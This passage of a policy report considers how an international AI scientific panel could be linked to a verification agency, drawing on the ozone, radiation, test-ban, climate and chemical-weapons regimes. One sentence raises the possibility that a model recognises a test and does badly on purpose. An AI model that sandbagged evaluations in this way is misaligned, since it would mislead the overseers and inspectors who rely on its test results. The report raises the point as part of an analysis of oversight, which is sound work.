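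A council of states could instead vote on the panel's advice, as in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Governments that have voted for a threshold will find it harder to complain about inspections later, but voting takes time and opponents can delay it. The parties to the ozone treaty reduced such delays with a quicker procedure for tightening limits they had already accepted. In their survey of institutions, Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that broad membership matters more where a lasting consensus is needed.

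The third possibility is an automatic trigger, where a finding of a certain kind obliges the agency to act. No government could block it, which would matter most when the developer was American or Chinese. But false alarms are a problem. The Epoch paper includes a method for detecting when AI progress suddenly speeds up, which might trigger an emergency inspection. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but when the speed didn't change, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average.

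On real data, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just below the researchers' cut-off of 2. An automatic rule would not have triggered an inspection, even though the gap was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues recommend their method only as a prompt for further investigation. An automatic rule would also give governments and companies a strong reason to pressure the scientists, who would know exactly which sentence triggers an inspection.

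The closest existing link between an AI panel and an enforcer is probably in the EU. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of independent experts, which has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The European Commission's *Article 90*, on alerts, lets this panel warn the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk, or meets the legal conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The alert has to give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the model, but it doesn't have to. However, the enforcer governs only one bloc, and EU governments had pressed for national quotas before the panel was appointed, as Zenner (2025) complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*.

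*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) includes a milder automatic trigger. When it came out on 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers had signed it. They want UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, not an inspection. The institution would be responsible for raising the alarm, a job most of the plans assign to nobody. The call does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or how many runs they would base that decision on.

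An agency could use different rules for different responses. Further tests, requests for data and meetings could be automatic, because a false alarm that leads only to one of these does little harm. A mistaken pause in training or ban on chip sales would do far more, and few states would accept either measure without a vote. After a result like the 6 in 10 from May, the developer would have to allow a couple of hundred more runs, and the council would vote on a pause or ban only after seeing the results.

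## Earlier treaties that paired scientists with compliance bodies

Governments have combined scientific advice with compliance checks in several other fields, and the ozone treaty is the closest to a paired design for AI. It has expert panels, a committee that handles breaches and a fund that helps poorer countries comply, all under one agreement. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is recovering. The systems for radiation protection, the nuclear test ban, climate and chemical weapons each connect scientists with compliance checks in a different way, and their results have been more mixed.

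### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone.

The UN Environment Programme provides the secretariat for *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's limits on these substances at least every four years, starting in 1990. Three expert panels supply the evidence. One covers the ozone layer, and another covers the harm that extra ultraviolet light does to people and nature. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers what industry could use instead and what it would cost. Many of its members have come from the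 industries concerned, so negotiators could ask engineers whether a limit was achievable.

The parties can tighten the rules in two ways. To add a new chemical, they must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To cut the limit on a chemical already listed, they can "adjust" it at their yearly meeting. The secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a 1990 amendment published by UNEP allows a two-thirds majority to decide, provided that it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice.

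These decisions can be very short. In 1995 the parties tightened the limit on rich countries' use of HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". The number was a percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption and was used to calculate its HCFC limit. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties made the change "on the basis of the assessments". They made much larger cuts in the same way. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, after a new assessment, the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992, after another, they moved the deadline to 1996.

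An AI treaty could keep its compute threshold up to date in a way similar to the Montreal Protocol, with scientists proposing a lower number and governments voting on it without a new round of ratification. The ozone negotiators had an easier job, though, because a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whatever year it is released, while the same amount of compute can train more capable models as algorithms improve.

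Checking begins with each party sending the secretariat its own yearly figures for production, imports and exports. For 2024, 170 of the 198 parties met the deadline and 194 had reported a month later, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). The secretariat can also help countries compare one party's exports with another's imports. These comparisons are incomplete because importers named the source of only 72% of what they received in 2024, while exporters named the destination of 99% of what they shipped.

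UNEP's *Annex IV* sets out what happens when a country's figures look wrong. Another government can complain, the secretariat can raise a problem it notices while preparing its report, or a country can report itself after trying and failing to comply. An Implementation Committee of ten governments then looks for "an amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the yearly meeting, which decides what to do. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The scientific panels cannot open a case under this procedure.

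For decades the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee mostly dealt with breaches by agreeing a plan with the country and arranging help. The parties first suspended a country's rights in November 2025, when they stopped trade in HCFCs with North Korea. According to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), North Korea exceeded its limit in 2019, promised to return to compliance by 2023, and then exceeded the limits in its own plan in three of the next five years. The parties cautioned it in three decisions before suspending its rights. Few governments mind offending North Korea, so the case is weak evidence of how the parties would treat a large producer.

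The committee has had political trouble. Five of its ten seats were empty in 2026 until the parties held an extraordinary meeting in July to fill them. UNEP also reports that talks in 2025 on better licensing, illegal trade and data collection ended without a decision.

Poorer countries comply partly because richer ones pay. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, when China and India were still outside the treaty, and both joined within two years. The fund covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and the technology panel estimates how much money it needs. The parties appear to follow this advice less closely than the panel's advice on chemicals. For 2027 to 2029 the panel suggested between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, but in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years,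 as allAfrica reported. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million.

### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty required every country to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses, and reported production was close to zero from 2006. Foam in old buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so emissions should have fallen gradually as the foam lost its remaining gas.

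*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen, using air samples that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had collected at remote sites for decades. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

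Scientists can work out emissions from a concentration because they know roughly how fast sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks the gas down. In its simplest form, the calculation is

*E* = *m*(Δ*C* + *C*/*τ*)

where *E* is yearly emissions, *C* is the concentration, Δ*C* is its change over a year, *τ* is the average lifetime of the gas, and *m* is the mass that raises the concentration by one part per trillion. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, breakdown alone would have removed about 4.3 parts per trillion a year. The concentration fell by only 2.1, so new emissions must have put back about 2.2. One part per trillion of CFC-11 weighs about 24,000 tonnes, which makes emissions roughly 53,000 tonnes a year.

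Montzka and colleagues estimated annual emissions using models that divide the atmosphere into several boxes. Their estimate rose from 54,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, in the earlier period to 67,000 tonnes in 2014 to 2016. This is an increase of about 13,000 tonnes (25%), with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes.

Even with steady emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 would have fallen more slowly if air had been moving more slowly into the upper atmosphere, where the gas breaks down. Montzka and colleagues tested this explanation with three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere and found that it might account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more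 CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a pattern that had not appeared before 2013. Leaks from old foam in demolished buildings could have explained the rise only if the foam had started leaking about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* soon reported from investigations on the ground that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11 (University of Bristol, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*). *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then used measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and modelled the wind to trace the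 gas back to its source. It found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

Nobody has established where the rest came from. Few stations are close enough to industrial regions elsewhere to detect local emissions. The Conversation (2019) said governments should fill this gap.

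China announced tighter enforcement and inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. The inspectors found far less illegal CFC-11 production than atmospheric measurements implied, but annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. In eastern China they fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below their level before the rise.

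Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. Production may therefore have started to decline in 2017, before the 2018 paper came out, so the paper may not explain the whole decline. Publicity and enforcement probably helped to end production.

The treaty's formal procedure played a small part. The parties asked the technology panel to investigate, and the panel judged that foam was the most likely use, but the parties never formally found China in breach. China's own reports left out production by illegal factories, so they gave the committee no reason to act.

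The rise in CFC-11 emissions began around 2013, but the atmospheric measurements showing it were not published for five years. Scientists also could not determine from them how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because foam releases most of its gas slowly. Estimates of unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. That range is too wide to be much use to a nuclear inspector, but it was enough to establish that someone was violating the treaty.

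The parties have been slow to build on the success. A report considered ten possible sites for new regional monitoring stations, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. In November 2025 the parties set aside $100,000 to continue the work, with "voluntary participation" by the countries concerned, which a country hiding a factory would presumably decline. UNEP reports that the fund's executive committee has since added $9.25 million for three pilot projects.

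Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, also do not match what countries report. In 2025 the parties asked their panels to study the discrepancy further, and KT Press reported that it was still unexplained at the November 2026 meeting.

### Radiation: one dose limit and three bodies

Radiation protection divides the work between more organisations. The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955. Experts from its 31 member states assess how much radiation people receive and how it affects them. The committee sets no standards, but bodies such as the IAEA use its findings to write theirs, according to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025). The International Commission on Radiological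 Protection (ICRP), a charity that grew out of a radiologists' congress in 1928, sits between UNSCEAR and the standard-setting bodies and recommends dose limits.

The dose limit for radiation workers shows how a finding moves along this chain. In 1977 the ICRP recommended that no worker should receive more than 50 millisieverts a year. For comparison, a chest CT scan gives a patient several millisieverts. Much of the evidence came from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. In the 1980s researchers recalculated the survivors' doses, and by then more survivors had reached the age at which cancer is common. In 1988 UNSCEAR reported that radiation was more dangerous than earlier estimates had suggested.

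The ICRP then had to decide how much risk was tolerable, which it could not learn from studies of survivors. In its 1990 recommendations it put a worker's chance of a fatal cancer at about 4% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), up from 1.25% in 1977. It also judged that nobody should receive more than about one sievert over a working life. A worker who received 20 millisieverts every year from age 18 to 65 would receive 0.94 sieverts in total and have a nearly 4% chance of a fatal cancer. Under the old limit, that worker could have received 2.35 sieverts and had a chance of over 9%. The ICRP therefore recommended limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

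The IAEA and several other organisations adopted the same radiation dose limits in their safety standards in 1996. The European Union put them into a directive that year, and Britain's new regulations took effect in 2000. The United States kept its limit for workers at 50 millisieverts a year.

National regulators check compliance. Workers wear badges that record their radiation dose, employers keep the records, and government inspectors can examine them. The IAEA sends teams to review a country's regulator, but only when the country asks. The system therefore turns science into standards well but has hardly any international verification. It has worked fairly well because employers in most countries already answer to a regulator, and because governments gain little when hospital staff in a rival country are overexposed.

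The ICRP is the most interesting of the three for AI. It judges what level of risk is acceptable, which UNSCEAR can avoid doing, and governments can adopt its number instead of negotiating one. But it is a private body that no electorate or government chose, and the United States and China are unlikely to let such a body decide which AI models their companies can train. The process is also slow. Eight years passed between UNSCEAR's report and the IAEA's standard, and another four before British employers had to comply. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that UNSCEAR can be slow to respond to new issues.

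### The test ban: a network before a treaty

In 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Governments on both sides of the Cold War nominated the members, who were mostly seismologists, and asked them how countries could cooperate to detect underground nuclear tests.

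The main difficulty was telling a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. When the initial tremors are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces larger surface waves. Readings from one station may not be enough to tell them apart, particularly if the event is small, so the experts needed many stations with compatible instruments and a quick way to share the readings.

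The Group of Scientific Experts designed a global seismic network to detect nuclear tests and ran three trials of it. In 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged measurements for two months through the system that weather services use. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the seismic waves and four experimental data centres. The third began in January 1995, with many stations sending continuous data to a prototype centre near Washington. Diplomats were then negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they could write a tested system into it, down to a list of stations, instead of arguing in the abstract about whether verification was possible.

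The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and about nine-tenths of them are running. It has seismic stations, instruments that detect the sound of explosions in the oceans and the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. About two weeks after the first, a small test in 2006, a station in northern Canada also picked up traces of radioactive xenon. After the 2009 test the network found no such gas, although the seismic signal was clear.

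The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once the treaty is in force. It still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Until then, a preparatory commission runs the monitoring network. It sends the data and its analysis to the states that signed, and each state decides for itself whether somebody has tested a bomb.

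The experts solved the technical half of the problem, and their work has been useful even without the legal half. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else let their scientists keep working because a technical exercise did not commit them to anything. An AI group could likewise rehearse inspection methods that are still in development, perhaps at a data centre lent by a government. It would not have the twenty years the seismologists had, though, and its task might get harder in the meantime, whereas distinguishing earthquakes from bombs did not.

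### Climate: review without penalties

The IPCC is the most elaborate assessment panel yet built, but the compliance system connected to it is deliberately mild. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target and reports its progress every two years, with the first reports due at the end of 2024. A team of experts reviews each report, and other governments can then ask questions. Article 13 requires all this to happen in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". The reviewers may point out that a country has left a gas out of its inventory, but they may not judge whether its target is good enough. A separate committee of 12 experts helps countries that fall behind but can't punish them.

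Governments chose a gentler system for the Paris Agreement partly because they had already tried penalties. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a rich country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada, which was heading for a large shortfall, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and it avoided the penalty. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, although the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

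The IPCC connects to this system in two ways. First, countries must use its methods to calculate their emissions, so a tonne of methane is counted the same way in one report as in another. This link works well, and it is technical enough that few politicians pay attention to it. Second, a review every five years of the world's collective progress draws on the IPCC's assessments but imposes no duty on any particular country. Governments can resist even this nonbinding use of science. In 2018 the IPCC delivered a report on 1.5°C of warming that the climate conference had requested, and the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" it.

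Global emissions were higher in 2024 than when governments adopted the agreement. They would probably have been higher still without it, but a strong panel has not made up for weak obligations. Global Observatory warns that national reports vary in quality and can arrive late or incomplete, which makes them hard to combine into a picture of global risk.

### Chemical weapons: scientists inside the inspectorate

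The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) connects scientists and inspectors most directly, because it has both. Its inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with that of the United States in 2023, and they also visit ordinary chemical plants. The Director-General appoints 25 independent experts to a Scientific Advisory Board, which advises him on new science that affects the treaty, such as changes in how factories make chemicals or new ways to analyse samples.

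The board was part of the inspectorate but did not always have the evidence it needed. For years, a Russian chemist had described a family of secret Soviet nerve agents called Novichoks. In 2013 the board reported that it did not have enough information to comment on whether they existed. In 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's member states added Novichoks to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals in November 2019, under a quick procedure that needs no ratification, and the change took effect in June 2020. The rule changed within about two years of the attack, but the board, which depended mostly on open information, had not been able to warn anyone beforehand. An AI panel that could not see developers' internal tests would be in much the same position.

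### What AI has and what it lacks

Some features seem to matter more than the way a treaty arranges its committees. The table compares the cases on three of them.

| Case | What people measure | Can outsiders measure it? | Are there substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Yes, in the air | Yes, for nearly all uses |
| Radiation | Dose to each worker | No, they rely on employers and regulators | Often, such as shielding or shorter exposure |
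| Nuclear tests | Explosions | Yes, from other countries | Partly, through computer simulation |
| Climate | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Partly, from the air and satellites | More each year, but switching is expensive |
| Chemical weapons | Listed chemicals | Mostly only by visiting | Yes, other weapons |
| AI | Computation and test results | Partly, for large data centres and released models | Few so far |

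Each of the five earlier cases has a physical quantity, such as the tonnes measured by the ozone panels, that means the same thing in every country and every decade. AI has only computation and test scores, and the level of danger that either one indicates keeps changing. Global Observatory argues that the UN AI Panel would need a method it can repeat from year to year, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a policy has reduced the risk.

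The ozone and test-ban systems also rely on evidence that crosses borders. CFC-11 from China blew to South Korea, and North Korean nuclear tests shake the ground in Japan. A training run produces no comparable evidence. Satellites can find a large data centre, and anyone can test a model once its developer has released it, somewhat as atmospheric scientists can sample the air. But a developer can keep its most capable model private for months, and outsiders may learn about it only after something goes wrong, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

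Substitutes for CFCs probably explain more of the ozone treaty's success than its admirers admit. Households that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators, and some of the companies that had made CFCs could sell the replacements. Industry could therefore do what governments asked at a bearable cost, and the technology panel could prove it. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the same as the valuable one. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Developers can offer most customers a version that refuses risky requests, and a narrower model may be enough for many jobs, but a country that gives up the most capable models also loses some of the benefits.

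AI does resemble CFCs in one helpful way, since a small number of companies make the important products. The ozone treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries that wanted to buy them a reason to join. A similar rule could cover advanced chips. But countries giving up CFCs had cheap replacements and a fund to pay for them, and countries joining an AI scheme would want to know what they would get in return.

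## How far apart the two bodies should stand

An AI treaty could put its scientists and inspectors in separate organisations, as governments have done for radiation, or under one agreement, as in the ozone treaty. People are more likely to trust scientists who work separately from inspectors. But companies, national AI institutes and, in future, inspectors will hold most of the evidence about the newest models, so scientists who work separately may be the last to learn of a danger.

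### Fighting over a sentence

The UN AI Panel's findings are not binding, yet governments still argued over how much say they should have in choosing its members. They would argue harder if a finding could trigger an inspection of a data centre. Suppose inspectors had to visit any developer whose models the panel judged, with high confidence, able to break into company networks. A government could protect its own developer without denying the danger, by asking for "medium" confidence or for "poorly defended networks" in place of "company networks". The second change might even be accurate, since the simulated network that AISI uses has no defenders.

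Seats would also matter more. If a panel of 40 decides by majority, a finding needs 21 votes, and a country with two members can rarely change the result, though a finding that passed by 21 votes to 19 would persuade few governments. If the panel decides by consensus, a single member can hold up a finding, so every seat gives a government influence. A promise by members not to take instructions gives only partial protection, because a government can nominate someone who already agrees with it.

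Something like this has happened in cancer research. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has evaluated about 1,000 possible causes of cancer since 1971 and has no power to regulate any of them. But California law requires the state to list chemicals that IARC identifies as carcinogens, and businesses must then warn customers about them. In 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as a probable human carcinogen. Its maker, Monsanto, sued California, arguing among other things that the state could not let a foreign body make its law. The courts rejected that argument and California listed the chemical in 2017, but a federal court stopped the state from requiring the warning. Members of Congress also questioned why the United States was funding IARC. Thousands of cancer patients were suing Monsanto at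 the time, so the California rule probably explains only part of the pressure on the scientists.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

Health regulators try to keep such fights out of the science by distinguishing risk assessment from risk management. The best-known statement of this doctrine is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study the US Congress requested after critics attacked regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and other substances. Risk assessment means using the facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management means choosing what to do about it, which also involves cost, technology and politics. In a paired design for AI, the panel would assess risks, and governments would manage them with the agency's help.

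The EU's food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment" and requires assessors to work independently, objectively and transparently. Managers must take the assessment into account but may also consider other legitimate factors. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks, while the European Commission and the member states decide how to manage them. According to Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014), the EU introduced the separation to make clear where science ends and politics begins.

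The US National Research Council's committee supported the distinction but opposed separate organisations. It looked at four US regulators that had arranged the work in different ways and found no clear advantage in any structure, though it admitted that the regulators were hard to compare. It argued mainly that assessments were poor because data were scarce, and that separating the assessors would not produce more data. Separate assessors would also be less likely to deliver a report when a regulator needed it. The committee therefore wanted regulators to keep assessors and managers in contact, publish a written assessment before choosing a policy, and let independent scientists review it. D. Warner North, a member of the committee, also argued for a better process rather than a new institution ten years later, in the Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993).

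This is good advice for an AI agency, but the committee was studying regulators that all answered to one government. China would have much more reason to distrust a scientist paid by an agency it thought the United States controlled, and the United States would have as much reason to distrust one paid by an agency it thought China controlled. The case for separate organisations is therefore stronger between rival states than among regulators within one government.

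The committee also noticed that politics enters the assessment itself. Toxicologists usually give animals large doses of a chemical, while people encounter small ones, so someone has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of small doses from those of large ones. The data often don't show which model is right, and the choice can make a chemical look dangerous or harmless. The committee recommended written guidelines that would fix such choices in advance but let assessors depart from them when the evidence in a particular case justified it.

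AI assessors face similar choices, such as how well a successful attack on an undefended simulated network predicts success against real ones, and what to conclude from a low score if the model may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose. If a panel published its answers before anyone ran the tests, governments would have to argue about the method without knowing whose developer would benefit. This protection would take little effort and would work wherever the panel sat.

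European food law lets authorities take provisional measures when an assessment identifies a possible harm but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time. A verification agency with this power could act before the panel was sure. Governments would then gain less by inserting doubts into the panel's reports, because doubt alone would not prevent action.

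### What makes people believe an assessment

Keeping politics away from scientists makes them more credible, but Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that an assessment influences decisions only if its audiences also find it salient and legitimate. A salient assessment is relevant to a choice they face, and a legitimate one comes from a fair process that considered their concerns. An assessment that is too weak on any one of the three is likely to fail. In one of their examples, the Global Biodiversity Assessment did not address the questions that mattered to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and the parties largely ignored it.

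The three qualities often work against each other. If scientists exclude decision-makers, the science looks more independent, but it may answer questions that nobody is asking, and the decision-makers may think the process unfair. Including them makes the report more useful but lets opponents say that politics has tainted it. Cash and colleagues based these conclusions on water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. None of these involved inspectors or rival powers guarding secrets, so the findings are only a rough guide to AI. The later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), recommends managing the boundary between scientists and decision-makers by having people translate and mediate between them.

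McNeil (2026) has already challenged the UN AI Panel's legitimacy. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the Panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" conceals political choices about what counts as a risk or an opportunity and which policies are worth discussing. McNeil's main example is the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few firms and countries. The Panel warns about this but also wants AI to spread quickly, which depends on investment from many of the same firms. In McNeil's view, the Panel treats being left out of the AI economy as the problem and doesn't seriously question who controls it.

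He is right that choosing the panel's questions is political. A danger that the panel never assesses is unlikely to get a standard, so the verification agency's inspectors will not look for it. A country that worries more about dependence on foreign companies than about cyberattacks might wonder why it should admit the inspectors.

One reply is that the panel should disclose its hidden choices, which is roughly what the American committee recommended for chemicals. The panel could list the subjects it considered and rejected, and explain why. It could also include every credible position on an issue, a norm that Morse and colleagues proposed. Another reply is to let governments choose the questions in public while scientists keep control of the answers, which is how the Council on Foreign Relations describes the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart. That would make someone answerable for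 the agenda, but governments could also keep awkward subjects off it, and they have already excluded military AI from the UN Panel's work.

Part of McNeil's complaint is about the Panel's mandate. He faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power and data. Recommending them would be a political choice, and the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate gives it little room to make one. Governments can make that choice, and McNeil directs much of his criticism at the UN as a whole.

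### Evidence the panel cannot see

Companies hold unpublished evidence, including test results, usage statistics, and harms they have observed. Pouget and colleagues warn that legal worries and competition may influence what companies choose to share. Inspectors could also see internal tests that went badly, logs of near misses, and how much computation a training run actually used.

Unpublished evidence brings its own problems, as the glyphosate case also shows. IARC used only publicly available evidence. A few months after IARC's finding, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA had also considered unpublished studies that companies had paid for. The Irish Examiner's *Variance in expert views on whether the herbicide glyphosate is carcinogenic* quotes EFSA as saying that these studies were one reason for the different result. Another reason, according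 to GreenFacts, was that IARC had also looked at the mixtures farmers spray, while EFSA looked only at glyphosate itself.

A group of scientists, some of whom had worked on the IARC assessment, objected that outsiders could not check EFSA's conclusion because almost all the references in the official report were blacked out. They also thought the report's summaries of several unpublished mouse studies pointed towards cancer, so the extra evidence did not settle the argument. In 2019 the EU changed its law so that EFSA publishes the studies companies submit, except for the parts that qualify as confidential.

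An AI panel could not copy that rule completely. Some test results are commercial secrets, and some concern national security. Others are dangerous in themselves, such as a record of the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious.

A panel with close ties to inspectors might also learn less from companies that share information voluntarily, because a developer may show a worrying result to a scientist who cannot punish it but hide it from one who works closely with inspectors. Close ties therefore help most with evidence that inspectors can demand. Pouget and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes could pass companies' data to scientists, but note that institutes with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office, may have a different relationship with industry.

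### Sharing secrets

Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would filter, aggregate and anonymise companies' data before scientists used it. Reporting requirements and "safe harbour" rules, which protect companies that report honestly, could encourage accurate disclosure. Pouget and colleagues leave the details to others, and the table sets out three ways an agency could act as the intermediary.

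| Arrangement | What it reveals | To whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly summary by the agency | Totals and general conclusions | Everyone | With few developers, readers can work out who is meant |
| Small cleared group of panel members | Test results and inspection files | Perhaps five scientists | Everyone else has to take their word |
| Shared incident registry | What went wrong, without names | The whole panel, and perhaps other researchers | Companies may not report, and famous incidents identify themselves |

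The closest precedent for a yearly summary is the IAEA's safeguards statement, which groups countries by what the agency could conclude about them and leaves out most of what inspectors saw at particular plants. The IAEA's agreements with states forbid it to share what it learns, except with its Board and staff who need the information. An AI version might report how many models crossed a capability threshold before release, or how many developers failed their first containment inspection.

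The fewer developers an agency inspects, the more a published total reveals about each one. Suppose an agency inspects two companies and reports 13 serious incidents between them. The company that had four can work out that its rival had nine. With three companies, any two could pool their figures and work out the third's. For this reason, many statistics offices refuse to publish totals that cover only one or two firms. An AI agency could give ranges or publish a year late, but year-old figures would be less useful to a panel trying to follow current developments.

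A group of Panel members with security clearance could see far more. They might read the inspection files at the agency's offices and tell their colleagues only whether the secret evidence supports a draft finding, weakens it or makes no difference. Panel members who work for large technology firms could not take part, because they would be reading their competitors' files. Governments would probably want a veto over the other members, much as states can refuse particular IAEA inspectors. If each major power used its veto freely, the group might have nobody left who knew enough to be useful.

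Readers would also have to trust the group. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot judge evidence for themselves judge it by who took part and how. A group with both American and Chinese members would probably convince more governments than further explanation would. The group could also publish how many models it had looked at and which kinds of test the inspectors used, without naming any company.

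An incident registry would collect reports of failures and near misses from developers and institutes. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons with the regulator and the airlines. An AI registry could work the same way, with a separate duty to report serious harm directly to the agency. This arrangement suits near misses best, because a company has little reason to report one if inspectors will read the report. Some of those involved would still be recognizable with the names removed, as in an entry about 1,200 agents and a break-in at a company that hosts AI models.

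The panel could use the summary and the registry for its ordinary reports, since neither requires anyone to trust five people. It would need the cleared group mainly when states planned to base a threshold on a finding that published evidence could not settle.

Morse and colleagues suggest another route, an advisory council of large and small AI companies that would meet the experts at least three times a year. They think companies will share more if the meetings are regular. The companies, which have the most to lose, would also comment on the draft annual report. Giving them this access in exchange for information seems reasonable while the report only informs governments. If the report could trigger an inspection, the companies would have a strong incentive to use the meetings to lobby.

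### Three ways to arrange it

| | Separate organisations | Two organs under one treaty | Advisory board inside the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Highest, because the agency controls neither the scientists' jobs nor their budget | Good, if the scientists control their own text | Lowest among outsiders, because the agency's head usually appoints the board |
| Access to evidence | Poorest, and needs a special agreement | The treaty can grant it from the start | Best in principle, though the agency decides what to show |
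| Speed | Slow, because the panel sets its own timetable | Moderate, if the treaty sets deadlines for answers | Fast |
| Cost | Two secretariats, though the UN already has a panel | One secretariat, but a long negotiation | Cheapest to run |

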